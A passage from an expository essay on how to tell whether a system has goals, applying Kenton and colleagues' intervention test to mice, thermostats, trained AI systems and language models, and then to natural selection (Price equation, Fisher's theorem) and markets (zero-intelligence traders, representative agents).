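Kenton and colleagues count the mouse as an agent if it would change its policy in response to such changes. A mouse that simply prefers the right would never change its policy. A mouse that always chooses the side where the cheese usually is would adapt if the cheese were moved, but would make the worse choice whenever the ice reversed its movements. In the last row of the table, right is still the better choice, so an experimenter who sees the mouse keep going right cannot conclude that it is indifferent to cheese.

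Kenton and colleagues describe such experiments using two kinds of variable. *Object-level variables* record what happens on one occasion: the direction the mouse chooses (D), where it ends up (X), and whether it gets the cheese (U). Each has a *mechanism variable*, written with a tilde, which sets the rule that the object-level variable follows. D̃ is the mouse's policy, X̃ is how slippery the ice is (p), and Ũ is where the cheese tends to be (q).

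Suppose the mouse goes through many rounds and can learn only from earlier ones. If an experimenter interferes with an object-level variable in a single round, after the mouse has settled on a policy, the mouse can't adapt. If she changes a mechanism, the change applies in every round and the mouse can learn about it. Similarly, a snake can't adjust to a frog that jumps mid-strike, but if frogs always jumped the same way, it might learn to aim ahead of them. People can learn about a change much faster, because somebody can tell them.

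### Telling a goal from a means

The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, keeps the others fixed, and checks which of them respond. The mouse's policy responds both to the ice and to the usual position of the cheese, so the causal diagram has arrows from X̃ to D̃ and from Ũ to D̃. These arrows show what the mouse adapts to, but not what it wants. For that, the experimenter has to cut some of the connections and let the mouse learn that she has done so:

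- **Cutting the outcome off from its consequences.** If the mouse gets cheese at random, wherever it ends up, it no longer has any reason to care about the ice. Its policy should stop responding to changes in p, which shows that its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. Getting the cheese leads to nothing further in this model, so there is nothing to cut, and the arrow from Ũ remains.
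- **Cutting the choice off from its effects.** If the experimenter carries the mouse to a random side whatever it chooses, its choice can't help it get cheese. If its policy still changes whenever the cheese moves, it wasn't changing in order to get cheese. A reflex that turns the mouse towards the usual side would show up here.

Kenton and colleagues call an arrow *terminal* if the response remains when the outcome's consequences are cut off but disappears when the choice has no effects. The variable at the start of a terminal arrow is a utility, something the system cares about for its own sake, and the variable at its end is a decision. The mouse's diagram has one terminal arrow, from Ũ to D̃, so its goal is the cheese and its decision is which way to go. The experimenter didn't need to know either beforehand. The method can therefore separate ends from means, which a score based only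 on predicting behaviour may be unable to do.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure gives the correct diagram under five assumptions, some of them demanding. Agents must respond optimally to every change and never switch between equally good policies without a reason. A real mouse might well keep running towards the cheese after learning that running makes no difference, much as people press a lift button that is already lit. Its running would then not count as a decision under the strict criterion.

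The procedure can also go wrong when several agents interact. It treats a person and a robot as a single agent if they share exactly the same goal. It also fails to detect someone who returns favours only because a reputation for doing so makes other people help her. Each favour benefits somebody else, and she gains only because others respond to her policy.

### Rocks, thermostats and training

A rock that happens to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would be no bigger if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues use this example to criticise Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices, which is based only on what a system actually does and so might classify an accident as a goal. The rock is not the best example, since "it stays where it is" describes its behaviour as briefly as any goal would. But more elaborate behaviour could also be optimal by accident, and observing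 more of the same behaviour would not reveal the accident.

If a plumber chose the rock, she would have chosen a bigger one for a wider pipe, so the plumber and the rock together do adapt. Kenton and colleagues reason in the same way about a thermostat. It can't adapt to a heater that cools the room, but its designers would have made a different thermostat if they had known about such a heater. The thermostat is therefore an agent only when considered together with the process that created it.

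Kenton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Most systems trained this way would change their policy only if someone retrained them in a different environment. They therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces. They consider it an insight that simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that created them.

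This argument resembles the history test, but it depends on what a process *would have* produced if its actions had different effects, not on why it kept what it did. The two tests can give different results. Suppose a builder fits the same model of thermostat in every house without checking what the heater does. Manufacturers may have kept making that model because it keeps rooms warm, in which case keeping rooms warm is its selected effect. But the builder and the thermostat together would not adapt to a heater that cools.

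The test also becomes very easy to pass when it includes the system's creator. A hammer and its maker would together count as an agent, because the maker would have made a different tool if nails had been different, but we learn almost nothing about the hammer from this. Similarly, engineers can use the fact that a training process adapts to predict what retraining would do, but not how the frozen network will behave when its actions have new effects.

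The creation process can still matter a great deal for safety. One worry is that systems that recommend online content may push people towards extreme opinions, because extreme opinions make clicks easier to predict. A proposed remedy was to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that changing those opinions would not increase its reward. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers usually build such a model from past clicks. If people began to respond differently to recommendations, the model's predictions would change, and training would then produce different recommendations. The whole system would adapt to its own influence on people's opinions, even though the diagram used to defend the proposal seemed to rule this out.

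### Frozen models that adapt during a conversation

A language model with frozen parameters can still change its behavior during a conversation, because its input includes the conversation so far. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, adopt Kenton and colleagues' definition but treat agency as a matter of degree. They hold that a thermostat doesn't adapt at all, whereas a language model adapts by using its context. Some robotic grippers go further and update their parameters after successes and failures, and people can reflect on their strategy and replace it. This ranking is a conceptual proposal, not an experimental result.

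Whether a frozen model can pass the intervention test depends on how its policy is defined. If the policy is the complete rule that takes conversations to replies, it never changes. But an investigator could divide a long session into rounds and define the policy as how the model acts in the later ones. Kenton and colleagues do something similar with a program that repeatedly chooses among several options and receives a reward. Its policy in one round depends on earlier rounds, although its code can stay the same, and it would be odd to treat a frozen language model differently.

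Suppose a model moves a cursor to a target using two commands, "left" and "right", and an experimenter secretly reverses their effects in half of the sessions. If the model switches to the opposite command after a few failures and then reaches the target reliably, it has adapted to what its actions do. The experimenter could also tell the model about the reversal. To find out whether the model pursues the target for its own sake, she could make the cursor's position irrelevant to the user's task and tell it so. If the model then stops moving the cursor there, reaching the target was only a means of completing the task.

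Passing this test once would not be strong evidence of a general ability to pursue the target. Training may have given the model a simple rule, such as using the other command whenever the last one made things worse. That rule works after a reversal but might fail if commands took effect three steps late. Block's conversation machine could also adapt, for up to an hour, because its list includes sensible replies to someone who announces that the rules have changed. Some theorems show that a system that adapts well enough to a wide enough range of changes must have learned a model of its surroundings, but reversing a few commands does not test a wide range of changes.

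### Labels, degrees and experiments nobody can do

MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom helped write this account, object that it requires someone to label certain variables as mechanisms in advance and never defines what makes a variable a mechanism. A diagram of a mouse can include mechanism variables or omit them, and the procedure finds an agent only when they are included.

In practice, the labels "mechanism" and "object-level" correspond to different kinds of change the experimenter makes. She changes a mechanism in a way that the system can learn about before it settles on a policy, and she changes an object-level variable afterwards. A diagram without mechanisms describes the mouse under one fixed set of conditions, so it doesn't show how the mouse would respond to others.

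But the choice of variables still affects the answer. Kenton and colleagues describe a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer so that the finished thermometer will give correct readings. If the model includes all three, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the goal. The thermometer becomes the decision if the modeller leaves out the blueprint, and the goal if she leaves out the readings. These are all reasonable descriptions of the same events, but a modeller who leaves out a system's actual goal will mistake a means for an end.

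MacDermott and colleagues also object that the procedure gives a yes-or-no verdict on something that comes in degrees. This is true of the verdict but less true of the experiments behind it, because they show which changes a system responds to. One mouse might learn to follow the cheese but never get used to reversed ice, while another copes with both. An experimenter could also record how quickly each mouse adapts. MacDermott and colleagues suggest calculating their own score, maximum entropy goal-directedness, under changed conditions, which might separate real goals from those that merely fit a system's behaviour in familiar situations, but they left this to future work.

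Their most practical objection is that the method is theoretical and hard to apply. The full procedure requires changing each mechanism while keeping all the others fixed, and making sure that the system can learn about the change. This is realistic for a program in a simulated world, but nobody can keep the rest of a national economy fixed while changing one part of it. Kenton and colleagues had already suggested running the procedure as a thought experiment or working from a system's known design. These alternatives are enough for a thermostat, but they help much less with a trained network, because even the engineers who trained it may not know what it would do.

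Even when an experiment is possible, a failure to adapt is hard to interpret. Someone who drives to buy milk from a shop that has closed down still wants milk but doesn't know about the closure. A system may also have missed the change, be unable to learn from it, or have no reason to alter its policy, like a mouse that keeps turning right for cheese when the cheese is there 60% of the time. Successful adaptation is better evidence if the system adapted without outside help. If engineers had to retrain a network before its behaviour changed, the result shows what retraining does, and the original network may never have had the goal.

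## Applying the tests to evolution

A population of bacteria can become resistant to an antibiotic without any single bacterium changing what it does. The resistant bacteria leave more descendants than the others, and after enough generations most of the population is resistant. Treating evolution as an agent is therefore different from treating organisms as agents, because a population can adapt even if none of its members does.

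### Organisms as agents and selection as an agent

The philosopher Samir Okasha separated these two ideas in a 2018 book. Wilson's review of the book, also titled *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, illustrates one of them with a cactus. Biologists may treat the cactus as an agent trying to survive, and its spines as a strategy for keeping animals from eating it. Okasha calls this type 1 agential thinking. Type 2 treats natural selection itself as the agent, a "Mother Nature" who picks good variants and rejects bad ones.

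Okasha defends type 1 thinking under certain conditions but thinks biologists should give up type 2. Veit (2021) explains in *Agential thinking* that Okasha rejects type 2 because the idea of Mother Nature encourages the common mistake of thinking that selection is heading towards ever higher fitness and perfectly adapted organisms.

Even type 1 thinking is usually a metaphor. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) gives the example of worker honeybees, which eat the eggs that other workers lay. A biologist might say they do this because they want the queen's offspring to grow up instead. A bee's nervous system is too simple for this to be literally true, so "want" refers to the behaviour's evolutionary function.

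Okasha gives a reason to talk about goals and not just functions: functions belong to traits, whereas goals belong to whole organisms. A meerkat's alarm call has a function, but the meerkat itself wants to warn its companions. Inferring one goal for the whole animal from the functions of its many traits assumes that the traits work together.

### Unity of purpose

Okasha calls this assumption unity of purpose. An organism has it if its traits evolved because they contributed to a single overall goal, the organism's fitness. Attributing goals to a person requires a similar unity, because if her aims conflict badly enough, we can no longer say what she is trying to achieve.

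Segregation distorters are genes that get into more than half of a carrier's sperm or eggs, and they can spread even if they harm the animals that carry them. Normally, half of a male fruit fly's sperm carry an X chromosome and half carry a Y. In *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males have an X chromosome with genes that destroy the Y-bearing sperm. These males produce far fewer working sperm, but all of those sperm carry the X. Assuming that the fly is trying to reproduce therefore helps a biologist explain its courtship but not its sperm production.

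Parasites can also break an organism's unity of purpose. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may swallow it. The fluke needs to enter a sheep to complete its life cycle. The ant's foraging still helps it survive, but its climbing makes it less likely to survive.

The Price equation, published by the geneticist George Price in 1970, shows how a gene can spread at its carriers' expense. Each individual i gets a score pᵢ, such as the fraction of its copies of a gene that are of a particular variant. Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, writes the equation as

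Δp̄ = [Cov(wᵢ, pᵢ) + E(wᵢΔpᵢ)] / w̄

- Δp̄ is the change in the population's average score from one generation to the next.
- wᵢ is the number of offspring that individual i has, and w̄ is the average of these numbers.
- Cov(wᵢ, pᵢ) is the covariance between offspring and score. It is positive if individuals with higher scores tend to have more offspring, and negative if they tend to have fewer.
- Δpᵢ is the difference between the score that i passes on and i's own score, and E(wᵢΔpᵢ) is the average of wᵢΔpᵢ over the whole population. It is zero if inheritance is fair and there are no mutations.

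Suppose one animal in ten carries a distorter as one of its two copies of a gene. The carriers score 1/2 and the others 0, so the average is 0.05. Carriers have 0.8 offspring for every 1 the others have, but they pass the distorter to all of them. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.8 − 1) × 0.5 = −0.009, which reflects the harm to carriers. Since carriers pass on a score of 1 instead of 1/2, the inheritance term is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04. The two terms sum to 0.031, and the average number of offspring is 0.98. The average score therefore rises by 0.031/0.98, from 0.05 to about 0.08, so the distorter spreads even though its carriers have fewer offspring.

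According to Okasha, such genes are exceptions because organisms have evolved ways to suppress conflict among their genes. This is why treating an organism as a single agent usually works.

Wilson objects that unity of purpose comes in degrees, for organisms as for people, so we can't use it to decide exactly when to stop treating something as an agent. In some flowering plants, mitochondrial genes stop the plant from producing pollen. Okasha holds that this can't be a goal of the plant. Wilson asks why we shouldn't say that the plant tolerates what its mitochondrial genes do. But a plant could "tolerate" any harmful trait, so this description predicts nothing. Wilson is right about degrees, though, and in his later paper Okasha describes the fly's disunity as partial. In practice, an investigator can keep the goal of reproduction for the traits it predicts and drop it for the others.

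### When selection lowers mean fitness

Natural selection can lower the fitness of a population, even though raising it would be the obvious candidate for selection's own goal, if it had one. Suppose animals meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators have 3 offspring each, and two defectors have 1 each. If a defector meets a cooperator, the defector has 5 and the cooperator none. Offspring behave as their parent did.

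If x is the share of cooperators, a cooperator can expect 3x offspring and a defector 5x + (1 − x) = 1 + 4x. Defectors always do better, by 1 + x, so they take over. The population's mean fitness is

x(3x) + (1 − x)(1 + 4x) = 1 + 3x − x²,

which falls from 3 when everyone cooperates to 1 when everyone defects. The table starts with 90% cooperators.

| Generation | Share of cooperators | Cooperator's fitness | Defector's fitness | Mean fitness |
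|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 2.70 | 4.60 | 2.89 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 2.26 | 4.01 | 2.69 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 1.44 | 2.92 | 2.21 |
| 6 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 1.64 | 1.45 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.03 | 1.02 |

Nothing but selection is at work here. There are no mutations, no accidents and no changes in the weather.

### Fisher's theorem

This decline seems to contradict a theorem. In 1930 the statistician Ronald Fisher stated that a population's fitness increases at a rate equal to its genetic variance in fitness, a measure of how much fitness differs because of genes. He compared this to the second law of thermodynamics. Variance can't be negative, so many readers took Fisher to mean that selection never lowers mean fitness, and then found counterexamples.

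George Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, argued that Fisher had been right but almost impossible to understand. The theorem concerns only part of the change in mean fitness. Each variant i of a gene has an average effect βᵢ, its contribution to fitness in the formula that best predicts fitness by adding up the effects of separate genes. If Pᵢ is the variant's frequency and each animal has two copies of the gene, the mean fitness W̄ is 2ΣPᵢβᵢ. With primes for the next generation, the total change is

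ΔW̄ = 2Σ(Pᵢ′βᵢ′ − Pᵢβᵢ).

Fisher's partial change keeps the average effects at their old values and lets only the frequencies change. In the version for separate generations that Birch gives, the theorem is

2Σ(Pᵢ′ − Pᵢ)βᵢ = σ²_A / W̄,

where σ²_A is the additive genetic variance, the part of the variance in fitness that the adding-up formula accounts for.

This theorem holds exactly for the cooperators and defectors. They inherit their behaviour from one parent, so the factor of 2 disappears, and in generation 0 the average effects are the two fitnesses, 2.70 and 4.60. One generation later, the share of cooperators has fallen from 0.90 to 0.84. At the old fitnesses, the mean would now be 3.00, a rise of 0.11, which equals the variance divided by the mean (0.325/2.89). But with fewer cooperators, everyone's fitness has fallen, which lowers the mean by 0.19. The actual mean is 2.82.

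Price concluded that selection always makes a population fitter for the conditions that existed an instant earlier. Since the conditions keep changing, mean fitness is about as likely to fall as to rise. He was disappointed, and hoped somebody would find a theorem about fitness measured by a fixed standard.

Bacteria also show that outcompeting rivals is different from multiplying faster. *Escherichia coli* have been evolving in laboratory flasks for over 73,000 generations in one experiment. Kokko (2021), in *The stagnation paradox*, reports that the evolved bacteria generally outnumber their ancestors after the two have shared a flask. But when each grows alone, the evolved bacteria produce fewer but larger cells than their ancestors do.

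Kokko also imagines a place with room for only two million individuals, half from an old strain and half from a new one. The new strain might grow to 1.26 million while the old one shrinks to 0.74 million. The new strain is then 1.7 times as fit as the old one, but the total is still two million. Once the old strain has died out, each member of the new one only replaces itself.

Grafen (2018), in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, replies that Price wanted something biology can't provide. What counts as good design changes, for instance when a new competitor arrives. Selection also works without foresight, so Grafen thinks we should measure what it does this year by this year's fitnesses alone.

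Grafen adds that some changes in a population's average have nothing to do with selection. Suppose that 20% of a plant population has two copies of gene A and is 1.2 metres tall, 40% has one A and one B and is 1 metre tall, and 40% has two Bs and is 0.9 metres tall. If the plants fertilize themselves and all have equally many offspring, the shares become 30%, 20% and 50%, and the average height rises from 1 metre to 1.01. Such a shift can also change average fitness, and it would be wrong to attribute that change to selection.

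Birch accepts the theorem but denies that Fisher's partial change is the whole effect of selection. Selection changes the mix of types, and the new mix changes everyone's fitness, so selection is responsible for the defectors' losses as well as their gains. Whether Birch or Grafen is right hardly matters for attributing goals. An agent that wanted high mean fitness would take the later losses into account, and if selection can't, as Grafen insists, it is not that kind of agent.

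### Four kinds of maximization

Birch distinguishes four claims that people might be making when they say that selection maximizes fitness.

| | Where evolution stops | Which way it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Mean fitness of the population | MAX-A: a population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if its mean fitness is at a maximum | MAX-B: selection reliably raises mean fitness |
| Fitness of each individual | MAX-C: a population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if every organism has the feasible traits that maximize its own fitness | MAX-D: selection reliably moves a population towards that state |

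MAX-A and MAX-B are true in simple models where a single gene affects only survival, mating is random and each genetic type has a fixed fitness. They can be false if two genes interact, because offspring inherit new combinations of genes, and a gene that helped the parent may harm the offspring. Both claims are false for the defectors, because their population settles where mean fitness is lowest.

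MAX-C fits the defectors better. When everyone else defects, a defector has 1 offspring and a cooperator would have none, so each animal is doing the best it can given what the others do. But MAX-C fits sickle-cell anaemia poorly. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects people against malaria, but two cause a serious disease. The population settles into a mix where some people have no copies and some have two, so not everyone has the fittest traits available.

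A defender of MAX-C can reply that such mixtures are only temporary. Peter Hammerstein compares evolution to a streetcar that makes several stops before it reaches the terminus. A mutation that protects against malaria without causing anaemia may eventually arise. Birch points out that this requires suitable mutations and an environment that stays stable long enough, and theory alone can't guarantee either.

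In his Formal Darwinism project, Alan Grafen tries to justify treating organisms as maximizing agents. He proved four links between the Price equation and the mathematics of optimal choice, using two technical terms. There is *scope for selection* if the average of some inheritable score, real or hypothetical, would change in the next generation. There is *potential for positive selection* if selection would favour some feasible trait, whether or not it exists yet.

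1. If every individual has the best feasible traits, there is neither scope nor potential.
2. If all individuals fall equally short of the best, there is potential but no scope.
3. If individuals differ in fitness, there is scope, and the change in each gene's frequency equals its covariance with fitness relative to the population's average.
4. If there is neither scope nor potential, every individual has the best feasible traits.

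The original proofs assume fair inheritance, no mutation, the same environment for everyone, and fitness that doesn't depend on what others do. Grafen later allowed for social interactions by replacing an individual's own fitness with its inclusive fitness. He concluded that we should generally expect something close to maximization, except in particular circumstances.

Birch thinks the links don't support this, because having neither scope nor potential is different from being at a stable equilibrium. The sickle-cell mixture is stable, yet it has both. Conversely, if everyone in a population has one copy of A and one of B, and this combination is the fittest, there is neither scope nor potential, but with random mating half of the next generation will have two As or two Bs. Grafen himself has pointed out such cases.

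The links also fail to establish MAX-D, because they hold even when evolution cycles. In some populations, each type outcompetes one rival and loses to another, as in rock-paper-scissors, so no type wins permanently.

Birch suggests looking for the conditions under which selection does maximize fitness, rather than a universal law. Some traits come close to an optimum, so these conditions must sometimes have existed. Grafen also makes a more modest claim in his 2018 paper than he did earlier. He argues that selection improves fitness and leaves aside whether organisms maximize it.

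### Testing the process

The candidate goal of raising mean fitness fails the prediction test because it predicts that defectors will die out, when in fact they take over. A short rule that mentions no goal does better: gene variants that leave more copies than their alternatives become more common. This rule also covers the segregation distorter. Saying that selection aims to spread whichever variant is currently leaving the most copies only restates the rule.

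Natural selection also fails the history test, since no earlier process selected it for its effects.

The intervention test is more interesting because lineages do adapt to changed conditions. In the example, suppose that a defector who meets a cooperator has only 2 offspring instead of 5. Its expected number of offspring is now 2x + (1 − x) = 1 + x, which is less than a cooperator's 3x whenever cooperators are in the majority. Defectors could no longer invade a population of cooperators.

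Now suppose that a defector who meets a cooperator still has 5 offspring, but two defectors who meet have only half an offspring each. A population of defectors would then halve every generation until it died out, so an agent that cared about the population would have far more reason than before to keep defectors out. But a defector can still expect 0.5 + 4.5x offspring, which is always more than a cooperator's 3x, so defectors still take over and the population goes extinct. This happens because selection depends on how a trait affects its carriers' reproduction now, not on what the trait will eventually do to the population.

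For the same reason, selection doesn't favor a change that reduces reproduction now but would increase it later. Suppose that two mutations together would double an animal's number of offspring, but either one alone would reduce it by a tenth. Selection tends to remove each mutation before both occur in the same animal. A breeder who knew about the pair could keep animals with either mutation and cross them. A small population might also get both mutations by luck, but selection wouldn't be the cause. A lineage can get stuck short of the better outcome, like a marble caught in a dent on its way to the bottom of a bowl.

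Natural selection is still an optimizer in the loose sense, but attributing a goal to it either leads to false predictions or adds nothing to the rule about gene copies.

### Testing the organism

Organisms do better on the prediction test. Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, explains that biologists often work out the best version of a trait and use it to predict how the trait will vary between individuals or species. Calling a version "best" requires an agent with a goal, but the actual trait need not be the best one. Treating an animal as if it were trying to maximize its inclusive fitness yields many such predictions, though they would be wrong for the fly's sperm and the ant's climbing.

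On the history test, most of an organism's traits have spread because they helped its ancestors reproduce. But a trait's selected effect needn't be the organism's goal. For example, freshwater plankton move up and down each day. The philosopher Larry Wright held that their goal is to keep the light around them constant, since they respond to artificial lamps, but that the behaviour's function is to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha thinks its function is more likely to be avoiding predators.

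Changing the light with lamps is an intervention test. If the lamps gave a more dangerous depth the usual amount of light, the plankton would presumably follow the light and get eaten. A lineage might evolve a different response over many generations, but an individual responds to changes in the light even when doing so lowers its fitness.

Some animals seem to have goals in a stricter sense. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for goal-directed action and argued that rats meet both. A rat that presses a lever for food should stop if it no longer values the food, and it should learn a new action if the experimenter makes the food depend on that action instead. Okasha finds the second criterion too strict, because an animal might act on something like beliefs and desires without being able to learn what causes what. Whether or not the second criterion is required, the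 tests are evidence that the rat has the goal of getting food, not of leaving descendants.

Other animals only look as though they plan. *Portia* spiders take long detours to reach their prey, even when they lose sight of it, and seem to study the route before setting out. Experiments showed that they follow a simple rule based on whether horizontal lines are in view. Assuming that a spider wants to reach its prey predicts its detours well where the rule works, but a spider without a plan should go wrong where the lines lead away from the prey.

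### A trap or a tool

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith warned in 2009 that thinking of evolution as a contest between agents with agendas is something of a trap. He granted that it can help biologists make discoveries, but thought it tends to mislead them about the foundations of evolution. He also thought that once people start thinking this way "it can be hard to stop", even if they mean it as a metaphor. As Veit notes, psychologists have found that people attribute intentions even to triangles and circles moving on a screen.

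Dennett replied that he had expected many bad examples from Godfrey-Smith but found none. He considers the intentional stance a strategic tool and sees no need for a sharp line between real agents and things we merely treat as agents.

Gardner, a biologist, defends thinking in terms of agents on the same practical grounds. Biologists model rabbit populations with fractions of a rabbit and even imaginary numbers, and nobody objects, because the models work. He adds that people are much better at solving some logical problems when these involve agents with goals. In his view, Fisher's theorem matters because it identifies the individual organism as the agent and maximizing its fitness as the goal, not because it predicts perfect adaptation. Okasha answers that biologists' fondness for thinking in terms of agents doesn't prove that it is useful, since the habit may persist where it does no good.

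The spider is the sort of bad example that Dennett asked for, since explaining its detours as planning would be wrong about how it hunts. Gardner's use of agents largely avoids this danger, because he makes no claim about what goes on inside an animal and tests his predictions against data. The risk is greater when someone moves from "this trait would be best for the animal" to "the animal is trying to do what is best for its fitness", or to "evolution will make the population better off". The plankton case shows why the first inference is risky, and the defector case shows why the second is.

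## Applying the tests to markets

Unlike genes, traders have goals, so a market that seems to have a goal may only reflect theirs. One way to test this is to replace the traders with programs that have almost no goals and see what the market still achieves.

### Traders that bid at random

In *The importance of structural rationality*, the economist Shyam Sunder (2023) recalls teaching a course on trading programs. His students wrote programs to trade against one another and wanted him to write one too. He and Dan Gode wrote a single line of code that named prices at random. A market of 12 copies achieved about 99% of the possible gains from trade, virtually the same as a market of human students. They were convinced that this was a bug and spent months looking for it. They found many bugs, but none that changed the result.

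In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) reported experiments with trading programs in a double auction, where buyers can post bids and sellers can post asking prices at any time. A trade occurs when the highest bid meets or exceeds the lowest asking price. Each buyer has a value for a unit and each seller has a cost, which other traders cannot see. The gain from a trade is the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, since the price only affects how the two share it. A market's efficiency is its total gain as a percentage of the largest total possible.

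The experiments covered five patterns of supply and demand. Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, summarizes the results:

| Traders | How they chose prices | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate business students | By their own strategies | Close to 99% |
| Constrained programs | At random, but never at a loss | Close to 99% |
| Unconstrained programs | At random between 1 and 200 | No more than about 90% |

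Avoiding losses isn't enough to explain the programs' success. Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, gives an example with five buyers, who would pay at most 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 for a unit, and five sellers, whose costs are 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The total gain is largest, at 24 − 9 = 15, when the three buyers who would pay most trade with the three sellers with the lowest costs. But the buyer who would pay 10 could instead trade with the seller whose cost is 9, the buyer who would pay 8 with the seller whose cost is 7, and so on. Nobody would lose money, but the total gain would be only 5.

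The auction makes such bad pairings unlikely because only the highest bid and the lowest asking price count. A program that bids at random between 0 and 10 will bid more than 5 half the time, while one limited to 4 never will. Buyers with the highest limits and sellers with the lowest costs therefore tend to trade first. Sunder reports that even in a simple model with one worthwhile trade and an unlimited number of traders who ought to stay out, expected efficiency never falls below about 80%.

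The result also holds when traders exchange two goods instead of buying one with money. Gode, Spear and Sunder (2004), in *Convergence of Double Auctions to Pareto Optimal Allocations in the Edgeworth Box*, found that random traders end up with an allocation in which nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off.

### How much the programs were trying to do

Gode and Sunder concluded that the auction's rules, rather than the traders' motives or intelligence, produce most of the efficiency and bring prices close to equilibrium, the price at which supply matches demand. Gjerstad and Shachat reject both conclusions in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* (2021).

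Gjerstad and Shachat show that the random programs' prices remain volatile. The standard deviation of prices within a trading period was typically 8.53 for the programs and 1.70 for people. Gode and Sunder had described the programs' prices as converging because they tended to get closer to equilibrium as each period went on. Tubaro explains that this happens because the buyers willing to pay the most and the sellers willing to accept the least trade and leave, so the remaining traders can only agree on a narrower range of prices. In the next period everyone comes back and the prices scatter again. Gjerstad and Shachat ask whether anyone would say that a wheat price had converged if the day's first three contracts sold for $624, $371 and $736 and the last for $514, and the next day was much the same.

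Cliff and Bruten show in *Zero is Not Enough* that even the programs' average price can differ significantly from the equilibrium price when supply and demand are asymmetric. A little learning improves the results greatly. Gjerstad and Shachat describe programs that use past bids and trades to estimate which offers will succeed. These programs reduced the standard deviation to 1.74.

Gjerstad and Shachat also dispute Gode and Sunder's description of the ban on losses as a budget constraint that the market imposes on traders. An exchange has a reason to stop a buyer from bidding more money than she has, but not from bringing more money than the good is worth to her, and it couldn't enforce the second limit without knowing that value. Gjerstad and Shachat therefore regard the constraint as a minimal form of rationality in the traders, who accept only trades that leave them no worse off. Tubaro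 reaches a similar conclusion. Sunder still considers the condition extremely weak, but he now describes it as an assumption that traders "have the judgment to avoid losses".

The critics are right about the constraint, but that doesn't show that an efficient market needs traders who aim at efficiency. A program that is barred from trading at a loss has no information about the total gain and does not act to raise it. Gjerstad and Shachat themselves cite a 1975 proof that if people propose trades at random, but never ones that would harm themselves, a simple trading process will eventually reach an outcome that can't be improved for one person without harming another. The proof assumes that trades don't affect bystanders.

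### Consistent people, inconsistent crowds

Economists often model a whole economy as one "representative agent" who maximizes a utility function. In *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, Kirman (1992) argues that this is unjustified even if every person in the economy is a perfect maximizer.

To see why, suppose that an apple lover owns 35 apples and always eats three apples with each loaf of bread. A bread lover owns 35 loaves and always eats three loaves with each apple. They can buy and sell at the going prices.

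| Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | Apple lover wants | Bread lover wants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 30 apples, 10 loaves | 7 apples, 21 loaves | 37 apples, 31 loaves |
| 1 | 2 | 21 apples, 7 loaves | 10 apples, 30 loaves | 31 apples, 37 loaves |

At the prices in the top row, 37 apples and 31 loaves cost 105, while 31 apples and 37 loaves would have cost 99. At the prices in the bottom row, these costs are reversed. A single shopper who behaved like this would pay extra for one basket on Monday and for the other on Tuesday, so no fixed preferences could explain her choices. Yet both people in the example are consistent. When apples become more expensive, the apple lover gets richer, and she spends most of her money on apples.

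The market in this example doesn't even settle where supply matches demand. When apples and loaves cost the same, the two people together want exactly the 35 apples and 35 loaves that exist. But if the price of apples rises slightly, they want more apples than there are, and the shortage pushes the price up further. A slight fall likewise leads to a further fall, so the balancing price is unstable.

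In the 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that the assumptions economists usually make about individuals rule out hardly any behaviour of this kind. Their results concern excess demand, which is the amount of each good that people want minus the amount they already have. For a whole economy of textbook consumers, it must have three properties:

1. A very small change in prices causes only a small change in excess demand.
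2. At any prices, the total value of what people want to buy equals the total value of what they want to sell.
3. Only relative prices matter, so doubling every price changes nothing.

Debreu showed that these three properties are the only restrictions, at least as long as no price gets too close to zero. Any pattern of excess demand that has them could be produced by some group of sensible consumers. We can therefore infer almost nothing about whether a market maximizes something from the fact that everyone in it does.

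Some markets behave like a single maximizer, for example those in which everyone has the same tastes and richer people buy the same things as poorer people in the same proportions. Kirman thinks few economists would find such conditions plausible. Even if a representative agent fits an economy today, it may stop fitting when the rules change. For example, if a government makes investors put up more of their own money to buy shares, only some investors will have to change what they do, and the representative agent that matched the old totals may mispredict the new ones.

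Kirman cites a numerical example by Michael Jerison in which two consumers each receive a fixed share of total income. Prices and incomes differ between two situations, *a* and *b*. The representative agent makes exactly the same choices as the two consumers combined, yet it prefers what it gets in *a*, while both consumers prefer what they get in *b*.

This is possible because the economist works out the representative's preferences from total purchases, which don't show who got what. It can't happen if the group could have afforded *b*'s purchases when it chose *a*'s, because then at least one consumer could have afforded her share of *b*'s purchases and turned it down. The economist must instead infer the representative's preference for *a* from the group's choices at other prices. So even if a utility function predicts everything a market buys, we can't infer from it what would be good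 for anyone in that market.

### An economy that optimizes something nobody wants

Sometimes a group of people maximizes or minimizes a definite quantity that none of them cares about. The simplest example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, and *Routing Games* (Roughgarden, 2007) works through the mathematics. Many drivers have to get from one town to another. They can choose a wide road, which always takes 1 hour, or a narrow road, which takes *x* hours if a share *x* of the drivers use it.

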